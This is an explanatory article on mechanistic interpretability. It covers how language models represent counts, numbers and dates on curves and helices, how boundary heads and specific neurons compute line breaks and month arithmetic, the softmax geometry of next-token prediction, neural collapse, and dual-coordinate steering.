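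When a curve is made of waves, rotating each wave's plane by the right angle moves every count along the curve by the same number of characters. An attention head can perform this rotation because it is linear. Most curves with this many bends have no linear operation that shifts every count equally. Waves describe Haiku's curve almost as well as principal components do, explaining at most 10 per cent less of the variance.

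### Finding the end of the line

An attention head multiplies the activations at two positions by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. Let i be the current count, k the width and θ the angle for one character. On a simple circle, the dot product is cos((k − i)θ), which is highest when the line is exactly full. If the head first rotates the count forward by five characters, the dot product becomes

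cos((k − i − 5)θ),

which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width each had only one dimension, the head could calculate only a multiple of i·k, which has no such peak.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights of several heads, which they call boundary heads. Applying these heads' matrices raised the cosine similarity between the probe directions for count and width from at most about 0.25 to close to 1. It also shifted each count's best match from the equal width to a slightly larger one. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

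A single boundary head, with one peak, cannot identify the number of characters remaining because it gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

The last step, deciding whether the next token fits on the line, can be done without a rotation. Late in the model, the representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and have little curvature. The token fits if its length is no more than the number of characters remaining, so a flat boundary separates the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other position 91 per cent of the time.

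Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional count subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" text, replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The same kind of replacement worked for the number of characters remaining. These experiments confirm that the subspaces carry the counts, but the results could be the same if the counts lay on a straight line. The evidence that Haiku needs the curve comes from the boundary heads, which apply an offset that is impossible on a line.

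Another test changed only the text, so it produced only activations that real text can produce. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. If these heads supply the count, "@@" should also disrupt it in ordinary prose. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the marker into the "aluminum" text, the heads attended to it and Haiku failed to predict the newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to lower the predicted newline's probability more. The study does not establish how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words of several tokens.

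### Adding numbers on a helix

Models could also solve addition by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation at a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination of a line and several circles a generalised helix. For example, 27 and 37 share a point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100.

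The helix in GPT-J was tested by giving the model a sum with the wrong first number, replacing the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measuring how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21. Using the real activation for the right number raised it by 8.34, using nine principal components by 6.13, and using a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work. The helix fitted in the correct order did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the activations contain some structure that the helix does not capture.

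Two angles can be added with the formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and small networks can use a different algorithm to add numbers represented on circles. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* gives a different, earlier account, in which feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer from slow waves, while attention layers use fast waves to determine, for example, whether the answer is even.

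### Which claims about arithmetic have held up

Periodic number representations are very common, but they are weaker evidence of how models compute than they first seemed. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in how often each number occurs in text.

A representation can have such a peak even if the last digit can't be read from it. Suppose a model represents every number below 100 by the sum of its two digits. On average, this sum rises with the last digit, which produces a peak at period 10. But 5, 14, 23, 32, 41 and 50 all have the sum 5, so no readout can distinguish their last digits. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap in trained networks when they compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text. The LSTM had the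 larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe for its last digit did no better than chance. The probe on the transformer scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Even when a probe can read periodic structure, the model may not calculate with it. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 4 12B with distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that replacing an activation's coordinates along them with those from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. With 22 directions, the replacement produced the other prompt's answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image. The 11 directions closest to the periodic waves recovered only 23 per cent of this effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

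That comparison favours Llama, because 11 directions were half of Gemma's set but more than two thirds of Llama's 16. Steering directly along the waves avoids this problem and also worked better in Llama, where it produced the intended answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent in Gemma, which is close to chance.

The difference may partly reflect how the models write numbers. Llama has one token for each number up to 999, while Gemma produces one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the directions that the output layer cannot use to choose between digits. The first digit stayed the same, but the next digit changed to the other answer's in 78 per cent of cases. They also found that text and image problems use different directions for the same numbers. Directions learned on one format recovered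 53 per cent of the effect on the other, but a rotation with a single rescaling raised this to 91 per cent, so the arrangement of the numbers varies less between formats than the directions do.

*Close enough?* (2026) cites two related findings. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that write a three-digit number as one token. Štefánik and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can be predicted from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves.

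The claim that models represent numbers with base-10 periods has held up. Good evidence suggests that GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B also calculate with those periods, but this does not hold for Gemma 4. Researchers had not explained the exact step that combines two numbers until they looked at dates.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 in layer 18, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not start at August and go halfway around a circle of months, as a model with such a circle could.

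Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, along with less distinct ones for longer periods. The same probes found the same circles when the model answered questions about months. The numbers 2 and 14 would be the same point on a circle with period 12, but they are 144 degrees apart on the circle with period 5 and 72 degrees apart on the one with period 10. On both of these circles, 14 coincides with 4, but it lies opposite 4 on the circle with period 20.

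The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout the model. At the last token, where the model does the addition, probes do not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer begins to emerge in layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama uses the same mechanism for months and sums. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry the answer in each task, then swapped activations between the tasks. Inserting the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Across such swaps, Llama gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the other direction, inserting the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made Llama output 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent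 of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. Even for month questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. Many of Llama's errors therefore arise after the addition, when it converts the sum to a month.

The researchers also moved activations around the number circles. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average the answers followed the target sum, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the method failed on some questions. Other parts of the activation evidently influence the answer too.

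Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 feed-forward neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent. For the first three tasks, the offsets are at most one full cycle.

| Task | No intervention | Only these 28 active in layer 18 | These 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
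| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Sums | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in Llama computes two values from the activation and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting month or hour and the other on the number to add. The angle formula requires products of this kind, so these neurons may perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. But for plain sums, both values depend on both numbers.

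Llama's errors also suggest that it adds the offset to the month's number rather than moving around a circle. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of questions when the answer went past December. On a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June. Larger offsets explain part of the gap, but accuracy was already down to 68 per cent for sums between about 12 and 24.

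The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Monday had to be numbered 5 to explain the swap results but 2 to explain the steering results, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They studied only one model and did not investigate how it turns 14 into February.

This is consistent with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed the answer by moving the starting day around its circle. Later layers can take the starting day from the circle and then convert it to a number. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along a weekday curve in layer 28, after the model has converted numbers back to days.

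### Interventions that predict a wrong answer

The rotation and addition accounts both predict that Llama answers "February", so correct answers cannot distinguish them. However, they predict different mistakes under an intervention. "Three months after December" and "two months after January" both lead to March. If Llama stored the result on a circle with period 12, inserting the activation from either prompt into an addition problem should have the same effect. If Llama adds the numbers, the first should produce 15 and the second 3. Feucht and colleagues found that prompts with the same month but different sums produced different numbers, as the addition account predicts.

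Deleting a shape is a weaker test of whether a model computes with it, because damage to the activation can lower accuracy by itself. Such damage is much less likely to produce a particular wrong answer. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, probability moved from the correct month to the months on either side, which have the wrong parity, a pattern that general damage would not explain.

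Researchers can correctly predict a model's mistake without knowing how the model does the calculation. Goodfire trained a small image model to predict the next frame of a simulation of a car driving through a valley. The activations for the car's position lay along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line garbled the frames or made the car jump. Later layers evidently read the position from this curve, but the experiment does not show how they calculate where the car goes next. Finding that out requires analyzing the components that transform the shape, like the boundary heads in Haiku or the 28 neurons in Llama.

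### Matching shapes to operations

Each shape makes some operations easy and others difficult:

| Operation | Suitable shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add an amount that wraps around | A circle, by rotation | The last digit of a sum |
| Detect a fixed gap between two counts | Two similar curves, one rotated against the other | Five characters left in a line |
| Check whether one amount exceeds another | A straight direction for each amount | Whether the next word fits |
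| Look up an arbitrary fact about a category | A simplex, or a separate direction for each category | The number of days in a month |

Lookup is the operation a circle suits least. A dot product with points on a flat circle of months gives a wave that rises and falls once a year. That wave might fit average temperature, but it can't fit the lengths of the months, which begin 31, 28, 31, 30. If the twelve months form a simplex, a dot product plus a constant can assign any number to each month, but the simplex needs eleven dimensions instead of two. A nonlinear layer can pick out single months on a circle, but with little room for error, because neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

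Thresholds need the least structure. Haiku's final decision about the newline works much like Qwen's comparison of two numbers along a straight direction. The conversion from 14 to February could be a lookup, but nobody has tested whether it is. A lookup would fit the error rate, which rises for larger and presumably less familiar sums.

A model does not necessarily use the operation that a shape is suited to, such as rotation around a circle. Unlike the small networks trained only on modular addition, Llama learned from general text, where ordinary sums are presumably far more common than modular ones. It also does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12. Reusing its base-10 addition for months may have been easier to learn than a separate rotation for every cycle.

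## Choosing the next word

The final activation h affects the next token only through its dot products with the unembedding vectors, whatever shapes the earlier layers use. Part of the resulting geometry exists before training, and the rest depends on where training puts the vectors.

### Cones and unreachable tokens

Token a has a higher logit than token b when h·(u_a − u_b) is positive, so the boundary between them is flat and passes through the origin. Token a is the most probable token when h lies on its side of every such boundary. The activations that meet this condition form a convex cone, so if "Paris" is the most probable token at two activations, it is also the most probable at every point on the straight line between them. Lengthening h keeps the ranking the same but raises the probability of the top token.

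If the unembedding vectors of the seven day names were evenly spaced around a circle, each day would be the most probable within a wedge of about 51 degrees. The most probable day would switch at the edge of a wedge, but the probabilities would change smoothly, as they did when researchers steered near the output.

Some tokens may have no cone at all. Suppose three tokens have the vectors 0, 1 and 2 on a line, so that h is a single number and the logits are 0, h and 2h. The middle logit is always the average of the other two and can never exceed both. The middle token's probability is

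1/(e^(−h) + 1 + e^h),

which is at most 1/3, at h = 0, where all three tokens tie. A model that samples from its probabilities can still produce this token, but one that always takes the single most probable token cannot.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, it is a weighted average of them, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (*Stolen Probability*, 2020) proved that some token on the hull is then always at least as probable as the token inside it.

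Moving the middle token's vector off the line gives the token a cone of activations where it ranks first. With the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), for example, the activation (0, 1) produces logits of 0, 1 and 0, so the middle token wins. Some models also add a fixed bias to each logit. In the one-dimensional example, a bias of 1 for the middle token puts it first whenever h is between −1 and 1. With biases, the regions need not be cones, and the length of h can affect the ranking.

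Demeter and colleagues found signs of the problem in small language models, but it began to fade as the width approached 200 dimensions. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test. For each token, they started from its own vector and searched for an activation that ranks it first. Whenever another token ranked first, they reflected the activation across the boundary between the two. If the search failed, they used a linear programme to determine whether any such activation exists. They found unreachable tokens in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of seven language models. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more language models and found no unreachable words.

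The problem is rare because the space has so many dimensions. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that random points in a high-dimensional space are likely to all be corners of their hull, even when they greatly outnumber the dimensions. Almost every token would therefore have a cone even if its vector were random. However, the model may never produce an activation inside a given token's cone.

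Complete rankings of the vocabulary are much more restricted. The three tokens on a line allow only two of the six possible orders, and Finlayson and colleagues counted 352 of 5,040 possible orders for seven random tokens in three dimensions. They also took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a model with 512 dimensions. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of those rankings.

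This restriction has little effect on the most likely tokens, which matter most for generating text. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, showed that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, agree that the narrow output layer does not limit which token can rank first. They look for its drawbacks in training, where error signals must pass back through the same layer.

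### What training does to the vectors

Training lowers the loss, −log P(y|x), where y is the token that actually came next. Each step moves y's vector towards h in proportion to 1 − P(y|x), and moves every other token's vector away from h in proportion to that token's probability. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar updates, so their vectors should end up close together.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proved that in a model that predicts well, and under some regularity conditions, the distance between two token vectors reflects how much the distributions of their contexts differ. The error is at most √(ε/p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The difference between contexts is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is smaller than p, which is a demanding condition for a word that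 makes up one token in 10,000. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

Another line of theory predicts that similarity of meaning disappears from the final activations. Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse in 2020 for classifiers in which every input has one correct label and all K labels are equally common. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, all activations with the same label collapse to one point. The K points are equally far from their centre, and the directions from the centre to any two of them have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, is an equilateral triangle for three labels and a regular tetrahedron for four. Every pair of points is the same distance apart, so the point for "truck" is as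 far from the point for "car" as from the point for "dog".

A language model cannot reach this state for its whole vocabulary, because K equally spaced points need K − 1 dimensions and models have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

Text also differs from such classification because one context can have many correct continuations. "San Francisco is famous for its" might continue with "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants". Zhao and Thrampoulidis extended the theory to this case, where the geometry comes from a matrix that records which words follow which contexts, much as word embeddings come from a matrix of word co-occurrence. If "beaches" can follow contexts A and B but not C, sharing that continuation moves the activations for A and B closer together.

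Long contexts pose a problem for this explanation, because nearly all of them occur only once in the training data, with a single continuation. In that case, the theory predicts that labels will be equally spaced regardless of their meaning. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this problem by training small transformers on three artificial languages. Every input had one correct answer, but inputs with different answers could share attributes.

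| Language | Example or form of the input | What determines the answer | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | "768, dark red, small circle" | Colour and shape ("red circle") | 800 | 8 |
| Sentence template | A subject, a verb, determiners and adjectives | The classes of the subject and the verb, which together select the object | 10,000 | 100 |
| Nested grammar | Words in nested brackets | The class of a word chosen by its position in the tree | 2,000 | 16 |

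In the nested grammar, the relevant word is the closest one that "c-commands" the answer, meaning the node directly above that word also contains the answer. This word isn't necessarily the last one before the answer. The number in the first example is an arbitrary label that makes each input unique.

The researchers computed the dot product between the final activations for each pair of inputs and compared the results with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share. In the label pattern, it is 1 if they have the same answer and 0 otherwise. For colours and shapes, the correlation with the semantic pattern rose early, to nearly 1 in some models, and then fell, while the correlation with the label pattern kept rising. In the largest model, the semantic groups were clear after 30 passes through the data and had weakened by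 10,000.

The two ideal patterns for this language have a correlation of 0.71, so a fully collapsed model would still score 0.71 on the semantic measure. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of inputs with different answers, and semantic structure still appeared. The early phase was usually stronger in larger models, so a lack of dimensions does not explain it.

The other two languages showed the same pattern, but less completely. With the sentence template, some similarity between different labels remained at the end of training. With the nested grammar, the semantic structure peaked later, and models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it.

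The effect does not require attention or depth. A much simpler model, which adds up one vector per input token and rescales the sum to length 1, went through the same two phases. The first phase probably occurs because all inputs containing "dark red" share that token's vector, so learning from one of them also changes how the model represents the others. Without the rescaling, the semantic arrangement was permanent, so the final collapse depends on details of the model as well as on the labels.

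It is unclear how far large language models go through this sequence. They usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, while these small models trained on the same examples thousands of times. The first few words of a text also have many possible continuations, which could help preserve the semantic arrangement.

### Two ways to average predictions

The distance between two final activations is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. A common measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

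KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

which is the extra loss from predicting Q when the true probabilities are P. Suppose two tokens have the vectors 0 and 1. Moving h from 0 to 2 raises the second token's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, and the KL divergence is 0.43. Moving h from 10 to 12 covers the same distance, but the divergence is only 0.00005, because the model was already almost certain.

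Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from this mismatch. (Their first author also led the work on category vectors.) Let A(h) = log Σ exp(h·u_y), the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The KL divergence between the predictions from h and h′ is

KL(P_h‖P_h′) = A(h′) − A(h) − ∇A(h)·(h′ − h).

The function A is convex, so it never falls below the flat surface that touches it at h. The formula gives the gap between A and that surface at h′. This gap is a Bregman divergence.

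The slope of A at h is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities:

φ(h) = ∇A(h) = Σ P(y|h) u_y.

Each prediction therefore has two sets of coordinates, primal (h) and dual (φ). The primal coordinates can take any value, but the dual coordinates always lie in the convex hull of the unembedding vectors. When the model is almost certain of one token, φ is close to that token's vector. The corners of a belief simplex represent hidden states rather than tokens.

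The two sets of coordinates give different midpoints. Take three tokens whose vectors form a triangle in two dimensions, and two predictions that are each nearly certain of a different token:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second prediction | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Midpoint in primal coordinates | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| Midpoint in dual coordinates | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |

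Averaging h averages the logits, which is equivalent to multiplying each token's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling. Before rescaling, the first two tokens each have √(0.98 × 0.01), or about 0.099, and the third has 0.01. These values total 0.208, so rescaling raises the third token to 0.048, although its probability was 0.01 in both predictions. Averaging φ averages the probabilities and leaves the third token at 0.01.

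Primal averaging thus favours outcomes that are probable under both predictions, while dual averaging keeps those that are probable under either. Park and colleagues illustrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. At the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable than for either caption alone. The dual midpoint divided the probability more evenly among the images that fitted either caption.

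Dual averaging matches a true mixture exactly in this example because, with three tokens in two dimensions, the average vector φ determines all the probabilities. With more tokens, many sets of probabilities have the same average vector, and the softmax can produce only one of them. Dual averaging also differs from a true mixture for the three tokens at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Halfway between near-certainty about the first token and near-certainty about the last, both methods give h = 0 and a probability of 1/3 for each token, while a true mixture would give the middle token almost no probability. Real vocabularies are far larger than the number of dimensions, so a dual midpoint need not be a mixture of the two predictions.

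### Steering in dual coordinates

The same distinction applies to steering. Let β be a linear probe for a concept such as male or female, so that β·h determines the probability of the female version. Ordinary steering, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of β to h. They propose dual steering, which adds the multiple to φ instead and then finds the activation whose dual coordinates equal the result.

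Suppose "father", "mother" and "friend" have the vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probabilities after "He is my" are 79, 1 and 20 per cent. The log odds of "mother" against "father" are twice the first coordinate of h, so β = (2, 0). If we add multiples of β to h until "mother" and "father" are equally likely, "friend" rises to 53 per cent. If we add them to φ until the two are equally likely, "father" and "mother" reach 40 per cent each and "friend" stays at 20 per cent, because its probability is the second coordinate of φ, which adding β does not change.

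Park and colleagues proved that, among all activations with a given value of β·h, dual steering finds the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original, if such a minimum exists. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the prediction, dual steering changes the rest as little as possible.

To carry it out, they change h in small steps Δh that satisfy

Cov(u)Δh = εβ,

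where ε is a small number and Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. Whitening uses one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, but this one changes with each context. When the model is almost certain of a few tokens, the equation may have no solution. They therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which first spreads the probability over more tokens.

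The experiments tested changes such as English to French and a verb's base form to its third-person form on Gemma-3-4B, and changes such as dog to cat on MetaCLIP-2. Euclidean and dual steering both produced the intended change. Dual steering had smaller side effects, as measured by the total probability of the word pairs involved, the KL divergence of the rest of the prediction, and changes in its ranking. For a sentence ending "to build and", Euclidean steering towards third-person verbs gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

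The only baseline was Euclidean steering along the same two directions, which were the average differences between the two groups of examples in primal and in dual coordinates. With the primal difference, Euclidean steering also preserved the rest of the prediction well for several concepts, although its ranking could still change. The comparison somewhat favours dual steering, which is designed to minimise a KL divergence closely related to one of the measures. The researchers also chose contexts in which three words from the relevant group together already had at least 70 per cent of the probability.

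The theorem's assumption about the probe did not hold exactly. Activations produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than activations from real text with the same value of β·h. Steering can evidently reach combinations that ordinary contexts rarely produce, even when the output looks reasonable.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses related geometry to generate whole responses. The method chooses steering vectors that raise a reward, with a penalty for changing the prediction. The penalty is half the variance of the resulting logit changes, weighted by the current probabilities, which approximates the KL divergence for a small change to h. It is used instead of the length of the steering vector. The method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its responses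 were about as diverse and coherent as those obtained by picking the best of many unsteered responses.

### Small changes that decide between two words

A small change in the logits can decide the next word. After "She poured the milk into the", the model may assign equal probability to "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε changes the prediction noticeably. The same change to two very improbable words has almost no effect, although it moves the logits equally far.

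In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested what this implies for the output layer. The singular directions of the unembedding matrix are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each has a singular value, which is how far a step of length 1 in that direction moves the logits. Xu studied the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters.

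For each of 1,024 passages of web text, Xu replaced the part of the final activation along the smallest singular directions with its average over other passages, and compared this with changes of the same length in random directions. The replacements moved the logits less than the random changes did, but changed the prediction several times as much, measured by KL divergence. In the two Qwen models, the effect was 3.5 and 4.1 times as large. Across the ten models, the most probable token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of passages, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for random changes.

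All tokens contribute equally to a singular value, but the prediction depends mainly on a few plausible ones, which can differ along a direction in which the vocabulary as a whole barely varies. Xu confirmed that the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values contained several times 5 per cent of the squared difference between the two leading candidates' vectors. Much of this is a general property of frequent tokens, since pairs chosen by frequency alone had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs. The leading candidates had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the pairs chosen by frequency.

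Flattening the prediction spreads probability over more tokens, so it should remove the effect, and it did. Xu also swapped these parts of the activation between pairs of passages in which one passage's second choice was the other's first. In nine of the ten models, this moved the odds towards the other passage's first choice more than random swaps did. The typical shift closed an extra 15 to 54 per cent of the gap.

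In nine models, replacing the part along the largest 5 per cent of directions raised the loss at least as much as replacing the part along the smallest, because the largest directions move the logits much further. The disproportionate effect of the smallest directions therefore does not make them the most important overall. Their average effect also came largely from a minority of passages. In a typical passage, replacing the part along them raised the loss about as much as replacing the part along random directions.

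The causal inner product from the work on category vectors also counts every token equally, because the squared length it gives to a change in h is Xu's measure of logit movement divided by the size of the vocabulary. It may describe how categories are arranged across the vocabulary but understate a change that decides between "cup" and "glass". Acharya and colleagues found concept directions mostly where unembedding vectors vary little, which is another reason not to dismiss those parts of the space.

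### The last layer and the layers before it

The best description of the last step depends on the question. Cones are enough to determine which token ranks first. To predict how much a change in h will alter the probabilities, we need the differences between the vectors of plausible tokens, weighted by how probable those tokens are. Dual coordinates and the KL divergence provide this weighting. Because it changes with the context, no fixed measure of distance can replace it.

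A circle of days or a simplex of animal categories usefully summarizes how some unembedding vectors are arranged. But once we know the vectors, knowing the shape doesn't help predict the next token. The softmax formulas also hold for an untrained model, so their accuracy is not evidence that a model has learned any structure.

In the middle layers, a flat boundary may not separate the activations that lead to different words. Suppose a middle layer stores a number x, two feed-forward neurons compute its absolute value, and the model answers "yes" if |x| is greater than 1 and "no" otherwise. The values −2 and 2 both lead to "yes", but their midpoint, 0, leads to "no". The region for "yes" therefore consists of two separate pieces, although the final layer still divides its own activations with a flat boundary.

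Middle layers also carry information that the model uses only to predict tokens after the next one, as in the small transformer trained on random bits. Two activations may therefore have to differ even when they give the same next-token probabilities, and a measure based only on those probabilities would treat them as identical.

The geometry also seems to change between layers. Zhao and colleagues found that the arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, while semantic groups could remain visible in earlier layers. Steering around the ring of weekdays changed the output in steps from layer 2 but smoothly from layer 28. Xu and Park and colleagues studied only the final activation and left earlier layers to future work.

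Attention heads in the middle layers do follow the same formulas. Each head uses a softmax, with a vector for the current position (the query) in place of h and a vector for each available position (the keys) in place of the unembedding vectors. A position whose key lies inside the hull of the others can never receive the most attention from that head. But the keys differ from text to text, so these cones must be recomputed for each text.
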